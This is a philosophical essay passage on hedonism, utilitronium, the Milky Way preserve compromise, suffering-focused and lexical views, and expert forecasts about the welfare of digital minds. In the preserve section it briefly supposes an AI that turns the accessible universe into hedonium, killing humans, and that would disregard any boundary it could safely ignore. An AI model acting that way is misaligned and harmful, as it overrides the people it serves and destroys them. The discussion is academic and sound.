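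A hedonist could answer that pleasure may require desires, plans and awareness of oneself over time. If so, the minds that Bostrom's AI strips down would feel nothing, and a hedonist would have to build fuller ones. The essay's author replies with an analogy. Suppose someone thinks that national income ultimately matters, but admits that we shouldn't maximise it if it stopped making people better off. That person really cares about people being better off. In the same way, anyone who would reject the endless butterflies if they turned out to be possible already thinks that something besides pleasure matters.

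The argument works against hedonists who rely on pictures of happy people to make their view attractive, but it doesn't refute a hedonist who would welcome the butterflies. A middle position is that pleasure counts only when it is part of a life. Its defenders need to explain what a life adds, and their explanation may well bring in a second basic good. The position might also imply that the pleasures of some animals don't count.

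The committed hedonist has a similar reply. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines", which are in a state of bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. If knowledge, friendship and beauty are valuable in themselves, this future loses almost everything of value. But if only experience matters, a future of striving, art and friendship wastes a huge amount of resources. If a happiness machine gets a thousand times as much pleasure from a unit of energy as a rich human life does, then for the hedonist, a galaxy of rich human lives achieves only 0.1% of the value it could have.

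Today these theories rarely conflict, because health, money and education benefit people according to all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to end as technology improves and people can aim at exactly what they value. Supporters of each theory would then see the others' ideal futures as nearly worthless.

### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom considers an AI that people have told to do whatever is morally right. If hedonistic utilitarianism turned out to be true, the AI might convert the whole accessible universe into hedonium. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes the compromise Bostrom would be inclined to prefer. We would keep the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could thrive for billions of years and develop into something greater, and the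 AI would use a hundred billion other galaxies to produce pleasure.

Leaving one galaxy to humanity would reduce the hedonist's total by about one part in a hundred billion. Humans would get far less than under Shulman and Bostrom's 2020 proposal, which would let them keep 0.01% of resources, or ten million galaxies out of a hundred billion. Even so, one galaxy is vastly more than humans have now.

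Häggström doubts that someone who took morality seriously could choose to keep the Milky Way as a preserve. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so the hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant. Citing it as a defense would be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive. The galaxy might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings as a preserve, or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones if the AI converted it too. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve would be worse than every other wrong committed on Earth. Häggström admits to sharing Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but denies that it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

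Häggström is right if we already know that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and can do whatever we like. But the compromise makes more sense as a bargain, because a hedonist who tried to take everything would meet resistance from nearly everyone. Giving up one galaxy is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting the rest by more than about one in a hundred billion, which it surely would.

But a bargain needs parties who can agree to it and enforce it. Bostrom writes "Suppose that we agreed" but doesn't say who "we" are. People now alive would be deciding for all their descendants, and perhaps for beings who already live in the other galaxies. They would also have to agree before the AI is built, or at least before it is too powerful to stop, because an AI that cared only about pleasure would have no reason to respect a boundary it could safely ignore.

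Pearce proposes a similar division, with an island of intelligent beings surrounded by utilitronium. The inhabitants would live on "gradients of bliss", always happy but to varying degrees, because an intelligent mind needs better and worse feelings to guide it. Pearce expects most objectors not to care what happens outside their world, just as people today wouldn't care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the Moon into utilitronium. That may be true of people who mainly want good lives for themselves and those around them, but it isn't true of someone who wants the distant galaxies left wild, or of a longtermist who hopes to fill them with friendship and discovery. Such a longtermist would lose almost as much under the compromise as the hedonist would gain.

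### How narrow is the target?

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most moral views set a target about as narrow as hedonism's. They measure futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future we could realistically hope for is 1, and call a future "mostly great" if it scores at least 0.5. The scale is based on gambles, so a future scores below 0.5 if a fifty-fifty gamble between the best future and extinction would be better.

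They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in our solar system. A hundred billion people live there at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Many people would think this is about as good as a future could be.

On the total view, it comes nowhere near 0.5. Value grows in proportion to the resources we use well, and about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. Using every galaxy isn't enough either. If each region adds its own value regardless of what happens elsewhere, some arrangement of resources will produce the most value per unit, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this arrangement would be far better than almost all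 others, much as a few experiences seem far better than the rest. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

A theory that values friendship and achievement could have its own utilitronium, a best arrangement of matter repeated throughout the universe. The repeated unit might be as large as a planet with a long history, or as small as a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. This assumes that each region adds value separately. If variety across the universe matters, the thousandth copy of a perfect planet is worth less than the first. The LessWrong wiki made this point in its early definition of utilitronium, which stated that no uniform arrangement of matter is best for complex values.

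Other views put a ceiling on value, which might seem to make the target easier to hit. Much depends on where the ceiling is:

- **A ceiling on the value of the whole universe** changes little. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that ours could add only a sliver. Over such a small range, value still grows almost in proportion to resources.
- **A low ceiling on the difference humanity makes** could put common-sense utopia at 0.5 or higher. But suppose we cap good and bad things separately, and treat them alike. If a civilisation across 10²² stars devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, that would be a whole star system's worth of misery, enough to cancel at least half of the achievable good.
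- **A low ceiling applied after subtracting the bad from the good** is much more forgiving. But it has a strange result. If millions of galaxies of happiness and misery exactly cancelled out, adding one utopia around a single star would raise the total from no better than extinction to mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that hardly any plausible view makes a mostly great future easy to reach. But they consider only views that can rank any two futures, which is a large restriction. If creating happy people is incommensurate with creating nobody, an idea Broome explored but rejected, then a small utopia needn't be worse than a galaxy-spanning one.

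They also offer a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A single low score can ruin an otherwise excellent future. Hedonium is an extreme case, with a perfect score for happiness and close to zero for freedom and diversity.

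The model illustrates the claim but gives little evidence for it, because the result follows from the choice to multiply independent factors. Averaging the factors instead would give an expected value of 0.5. Multiplying them would give about 0.17 if they always rose and fell together, perhaps because a wise society gets most things right.

### From survival to compromise

Bostrom argued in 2003 that survival should come first, but MacAskill now thinks that survival alone would not secure most of the future's possible value. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future will be only 10% as good as it could be if we do. Removing all risk of extinction would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

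MacAskill gives preventing extinction and improving the distant future roughly the same priority. He doesn't conclude that survival matters 36 times less, because it is much harder to see how anyone could improve the distant future than how we might prevent a pandemic. He also warns against committing to any particular vision now, which would rule out launching a hedonium shockwave as soon as someone knew how. He would rather reach a state he calls "viatopia", in which the risk of extinction is low, many moral views can flourish and society can work out what to aim for.

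Measuring everything against the best possible future can also mislead. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse warns that a future that scores close to zero could still contain far more joy and freedom than the world has ever known. A reader there asks why we should aim at such a small target, which we will probably miss, when we could steadily improve the society we have. Viatopia is a partial answer, since most of what it involves would be worth having even if we never reached the target.

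A small target may still be likely to be hit if people aim for it. In the companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. People might likewise come to agree on what makes a future good and then aim for it, but they are doubtful that this will happen. If there are objective moral truths, those truths may seem so alien that people don't want to act on them, and if there are none, people who reflect for longer may only disagree more. People might become more generous once they are rich enough to meet their own needs, but Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires today give away only about 6% of what their wealth earns.

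The authors therefore think trade between people with different values is the most likely route to a mostly great future. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that he expected the future, if we survive, to achieve less than 1% of its potential value. He has since raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of arguments like these.

Trade works best when the parties want different things, as when one side would be content with a galaxy and the other wants all the rest. It helps less when both want everything. If hedonists and people who value rich lives split the universe equally, and neither group sees any value in what the other does, each gets a future that only just counts as mostly great. If three such groups split it, no group gets a future that good. Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss threats. Anyone able to fill galaxies with misery could demand a larger share in return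 for not doing so, and would get the most from those who care most about preventing suffering.

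## Can the happiness of most digital minds outweigh the suffering of some?

A civilisation that ran vast numbers of happy digital minds would probably also run some that suffered terribly, through bad design, neglect or deliberate cruelty. Someone can believe that creating happy minds is good and still deny that their happiness makes up for this suffering.

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give foremost priority to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. Its supporters disagree about how happiness compares with suffering:

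- On a weighted view, happiness is good, but suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness.
- On a lexical view, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. The name comes from dictionaries, where a later letter affects the order of two words only if all the earlier letters match.
- On an absence view, happiness is only freedom from suffering, craving and other disturbances. A contented mind is then as well off as an ecstatic one, and creating either adds nothing good to the world. Epicurus and many Buddhists have held views of this kind.

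### One life in a billion

Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10³⁸ humanlike digital lives at once. If one in a billion of them were miserable, there would be 10²⁹ miserable lives, more than ten billion billion times the number of people alive today.

If each happy life counts as +1 and each miserable life as −*w*, the total value is (10³⁸ − 10²⁹) − *w* × 10²⁹, which stays positive until *w* reaches about a billion. If a miserable life is a million times as bad as a happy life is good, this future is still 99.9% as good as one in which every life is happy. On a lexical view, this future is worse than an empty universe if even one miserable life is bad enough to cross the threshold. On an absence view, happy lives count for zero, so the total is negative however small *w* is.

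On a weighted view, the share of miserable lives matters as much as the weight. If one life in a hundred were miserable, the total would be negative if *w* were above 99.

Better engineering could reduce the share of digital minds that suffer. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) proposes a strategy for building conscious AI that doesn't suffer. It treats suffering as a negative feeling that the sufferer can't wish away, and explores whether a mind could have a pain without experiencing it as its own. But even an excellent design might not be good enough on a lexical view, which holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. With 10³⁸ lives, the chance of extreme suffering in each would have to be below one in 10³⁸ for the expected number of cases to be less than one.

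### The very repugnant conclusion

Vinding's main objection in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* is that MacAskill never asks in his chapter whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones. The chapter does discuss the repugnant conclusion, but that needn't involve any suffering, unlike the very repugnant conclusion, in which enough lives barely worth living can make up for any number of terrible lives. Suppose each of the 10²⁹ miserable lives has a wellbeing of −1,000. On the total view, 10³⁴ lives with a wellbeing of 0.01 would cancel them out, and the supercluster has room for ten thousand times as many.

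According to Vinding, MacAskill has called this the strongest objection to the view he favours, which makes the omission hard to defend. MacAskill's next chapter covers studies of the trade-offs people make within their own lives. But a person's willingness to accept a bad day for the sake of better ones is little evidence of whether one person's pleasure can justify another's lifelong torment. Even within a single life, people disagree about extreme cases. Vinding cites a small survey of 99 people in which about 45% would not accept one minute of extreme suffering for any amount of happiness.

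Negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should minimise total suffering, avoids the very repugnant conclusion because happiness never offsets anything. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, argues that it has unacceptable results of its own. In one of his cases, we must choose between two outcomes for the same people:

- Everyone has a century of pure bliss, followed by a pinprick.
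- One person has a century of torture, and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain.

If a century of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, negative utilitarianism favours the torture over giving more than a trillion people bliss with one pinprick each. Yet the bliss seems better for every one of them.

Vinding answers with a mirror image of this case in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. In one outcome, everyone has a century without pleasure or pain. In the other, one person has a century of torture, and everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one extra faint pleasure. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise pleasure minus pain, must prefer the second outcome if enough people get the faint pleasure.

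Gustafsson responds to a similar case by arguing that people would find the trade worthwhile if the pleasures really matched the pains. Vinding thinks this assumes what is in dispute. Either way, both theories allow enough trivial experiences to outweigh a century of torture. A lexical view, on which no number of pinpricks or faint pleasures matters as much as torture, avoids this.

### From tortured lives to a lexical view

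Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a lexical view from two claims that many people find plausible:

1. Some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many happy lives we add to the world, we make it worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living.

Suppose the number in the first claim is ten billion. If one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad lives, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten million billion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the claim. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second claim, however many happy lives there are, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives, so it would outweigh the happy lives too.

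The argument assumes that we can rank any two populations. Mogensen finds it plausible to reject this assumption, but doing so makes little difference. There would still be some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, that no amount of happiness could outweigh, and ten billion is a tiny fraction of 10²⁹.

Mogensen doesn't endorse the lexical view, and thinks its biggest problem is that it seems to make the extinction of all sentient life desirable. A defender could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live a life below it. They could also reply that a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle what we ought to do, since we may have other reasons to preserve humanity. If these replies fail, we must reject one of the two claims. Rejecting the first would mean accepting that ten billion lives of agony could be better than a vast number of lives that are almost worth living.

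Rejecting the second claim seems more attractive. Some lives might contain goods, such as autonomy or meaning, that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh. Rich lives could then make up for tortured ones, but lives with only trivial pleasures could not, so we would avoid the very repugnant conclusion. This view suits longtermists who hope for a future of friendship and discovery much better than those who hope for hedonium.

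Some people arrive at a lexical view through Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. Mogensen thinks readers object to how the citizens use the child. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on the child's misery, even though rescuing the child would destroy that happiness. On this reading, a future in which happy minds live off the labour of miserable ones is much worse than one in which the same suffering happens by accident.

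### Where does the threshold lie?

Bentham's Bulldog (2021), in *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, argues against lexical views with a sequence of headaches. (Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonym of Adelstein's, and the post is separate from Gustafsson's paper.) Five headaches with 99,999 units of pain each seem worse than one with 100,000 units, and 25 with 99,998 units each seem worse than those five. If we continue, we reach a vast number of mild headaches, with 100 units each, that are together worse than the first headache. If the first was as bad as torture, then enough mild headaches are worse than torture.

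If each step multiplies the number of people by five, the final number has almost 70,000 digits, so no civilisation could contain that many headaches. But a lexical view covers imaginary cases as well as real ones, and its defenders still have to say where the sequence goes wrong. If there is a sharp threshold at 10,000 units, one person suffering 10,001 units of pain is worse than any number of people suffering 9,999. In a similar case from Gustafsson, a lexical view implies that a century of almost severe pain for everyone is better than a century of bliss for everyone that ends with a moment of barely severe pain for one person.

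In the reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding says that almost every theory has a sharp threshold somewhere. For a classical utilitarian, for example, one barely perceptible pain matters more than any number of neutral experiences. This comparison is weak because pains just short of severe have badness that adds up, whereas neutral experiences have none.

Vinding also answers that extreme suffering can be worse than any amount of mild suffering without a sharp line between them. Bentham's Bulldog objects that if there is no cutoff, every step in the sequence makes things worse, so enough mild suffering is worse than extreme suffering. A defender of Vinding could reply that it is indeterminate whether some of the middle steps make things worse. That seems possible, but the defender would have to give up the judgment that five nearly identical headaches are always worse than one.

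The philosopher Simon Knutsson has suggested placing a ceiling on the value of happiness instead. If all the happiness in the world could be worth at most a million units, it could never outweigh suffering worth minus two million. Enough headaches could still be as bad as torture. But once the value of happiness reached the ceiling, more happiness could not make up for even one more headache.

The writer Brian Tomasik, replying to Bentham's Bulldog, offers a compromise in which only astronomical amounts of bliss can outweigh torture. This avoids the sequence objection and may lead to the same practical conclusions as a lexical view. Tomasik grants that, by a classical utilitarian's reckoning, the future might contain several times as much happiness as suffering, perhaps even ten times. If the ratio were ten to one, giving suffering more than ten times the weight of happiness would make the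 future bad overall. So people who give suffering some extra weight may disagree about the future mainly because they expect different amounts of suffering.

### Does pain cost more than pleasure?

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that we underrate future bliss because nobody has experienced anything as good as torture is bad. Shulman gives an evolutionary explanation of why our pain may be more intense than our pleasure. That explanation needn't apply to designed minds, which supports Bentham's Bulldog's argument.

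Shulman turned this into a claim about energy. Let H be the units of pleasure per joule that the best possible pleasure-producing hardware could yield, and D the units of pain per joule from the best possible pain-producing hardware. By default, Shulman expects that H = D "by symmetry". Whether they are equal matters because if a joule could produce a thousand times as much pain as pleasure, a civilisation that used one thousandth of its energy to produce pain could cancel out all the pleasure it produced with the rest.

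In a reply to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has defined the units. We could call a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon" and ask which takes more energy to produce, but the question would have no clear meaning. One proposal in the academic literature uses the smallest difference in pleasure or pain that a subject can notice as the unit. Researchers might measure this in people who report on mild pains. Yet a machine built to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might not seem to suffer especially badly. Knutsson adds that H and D measure efficiency rather than intensity, since the most efficient hardware might produce many mild pleasures. They also leave out the cost of designing and building the hardware, which could be lower for pain.

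Knutsson's objection seems right, but it applies to more than Shulman's claim. Without a common unit for happiness and suffering, nobody can say that suffering weighs ten times as much as an equal amount of happiness, or that the future's total wellbeing is positive. This undermines both weighted views and the total view, while a lexical view requires only the judgment that some suffering is too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh.

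In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*, Vinding argues that equal intensity wouldn't show that happiness and suffering matter equally. Someone who has felt intense pleasure and only mild pain can still judge that relieving the pain matters more. Our limited experience may also mislead us in both directions, since most of us are as unfamiliar with the worst suffering as with the greatest bliss. Evolution may also have given us a bias in favour of existence, which would make us too willing to believe that happiness compensates for suffering.

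These points show that the evolutionary explanation can't settle the matter by itself, but they don't rule out that bliss far beyond anything we know could outweigh suffering. Tomasik admits that experiencing such bliss might change his mind, but he is unsure whether he would have learned something or acquired different values, as a person might after brain surgery.

Vinding also warns that if intense suffering motivates minds better than mild discomfort does, competition might preserve it by favoring digital minds that can suffer intensely. Pearce's "gradients of bliss" would avoid this by motivating minds with greater and lesser pleasures. In Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik is unsure whether such a system is possible in theory and doubts that our robot descendants would adopt it out of altruism.

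### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that somebody will create a digital mind by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. The survey counted a system as a digital mind only if it was conscious and had at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

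Respondents also rated the net welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first, assuming the first is a machine-learning system created by 2040. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), where 4 is roughly neutral, the 52 answers had a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4. One in five respondents expected net welfare to be negative.

The optimists thought developers might design minds to be happy, or train them so that success at a task feels good. Happy minds might also sell better or work more reliably, and some might be able to remove their own bad experiences. The pessimists expected people to treat digital minds as tools, giving them few legal protections and a lot of monotonous work. Training might itself be painful if it relies on something like punishment.

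Caviola and Saad recruited respondents through digital minds research groups, academic networks, and AI safety and policy organisations. Many had links to effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety, and Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The question about net welfare also assumes that happiness and suffering can offset each other. Someone with a lexical view might expect mostly happy minds and still consider the outcome terrible, and one respondent reported believing that positive welfare doesn't exist.

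The forecast is weak evidence about the far future because it concerns early products. Respondents expected companies to build most of these, and the median respondent thought humans would intentionally create only 37% of digital minds. A civilisation that had settled other galaxies might understand consciousness far better and choose its minds' experiences deliberately. Most respondents also doubted that super-beneficiaries would contribute much in the first decade, but they are central to the hopeful case for the long run. Respondents predicted rapid growth, to the welfare capacity of a trillion humans within ten years, but 10³⁸ lives is still 10²⁶ times as many. Early laws and habits could last, so a bad first decade would be a reason to worry about the long run, even though a good one would offer little reassurance.

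### The case for not creating them

The respondents leaned towards a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040. When Caviola and Saad asked them to set aside feasibility, only 8 of 65 called it bad, and the mean rating was 5.1 out of 7. Supporters wanted time to study consciousness, design happier minds and prepare laws. They thought little would be lost by waiting, because AI without consciousness could still provide most of the benefits. Opponents feared that computing power would build up during the pause, so that huge numbers of digital minds would arrive at once when it ended, and that a pause would prevent small early experiments from which people could learn.

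A total utilitarian could support such a pause by the reasoning of Bostrom's 2003 paper, because even a slight improvement to a future lasting billions of years would far outweigh a 15-year delay.

Never creating digital minds is much harder to justify on the total view, because it also gives up all the happy lives. On a lexical view, the case for never creating them is strong if some of them would inevitably suffer in a way that nothing could outweigh. The case is even stronger on an absence view, because a mind that never exists has no needs and misses nothing.

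But if one group decided not to create digital minds, others still could. If only careful developers held back, careless ones would create the first minds, perhaps in secret, and more of those minds might suffer. Even someone who cares only about preventing suffering might want a careful civilisation to create digital minds, if those minds could prevent greater suffering elsewhere.
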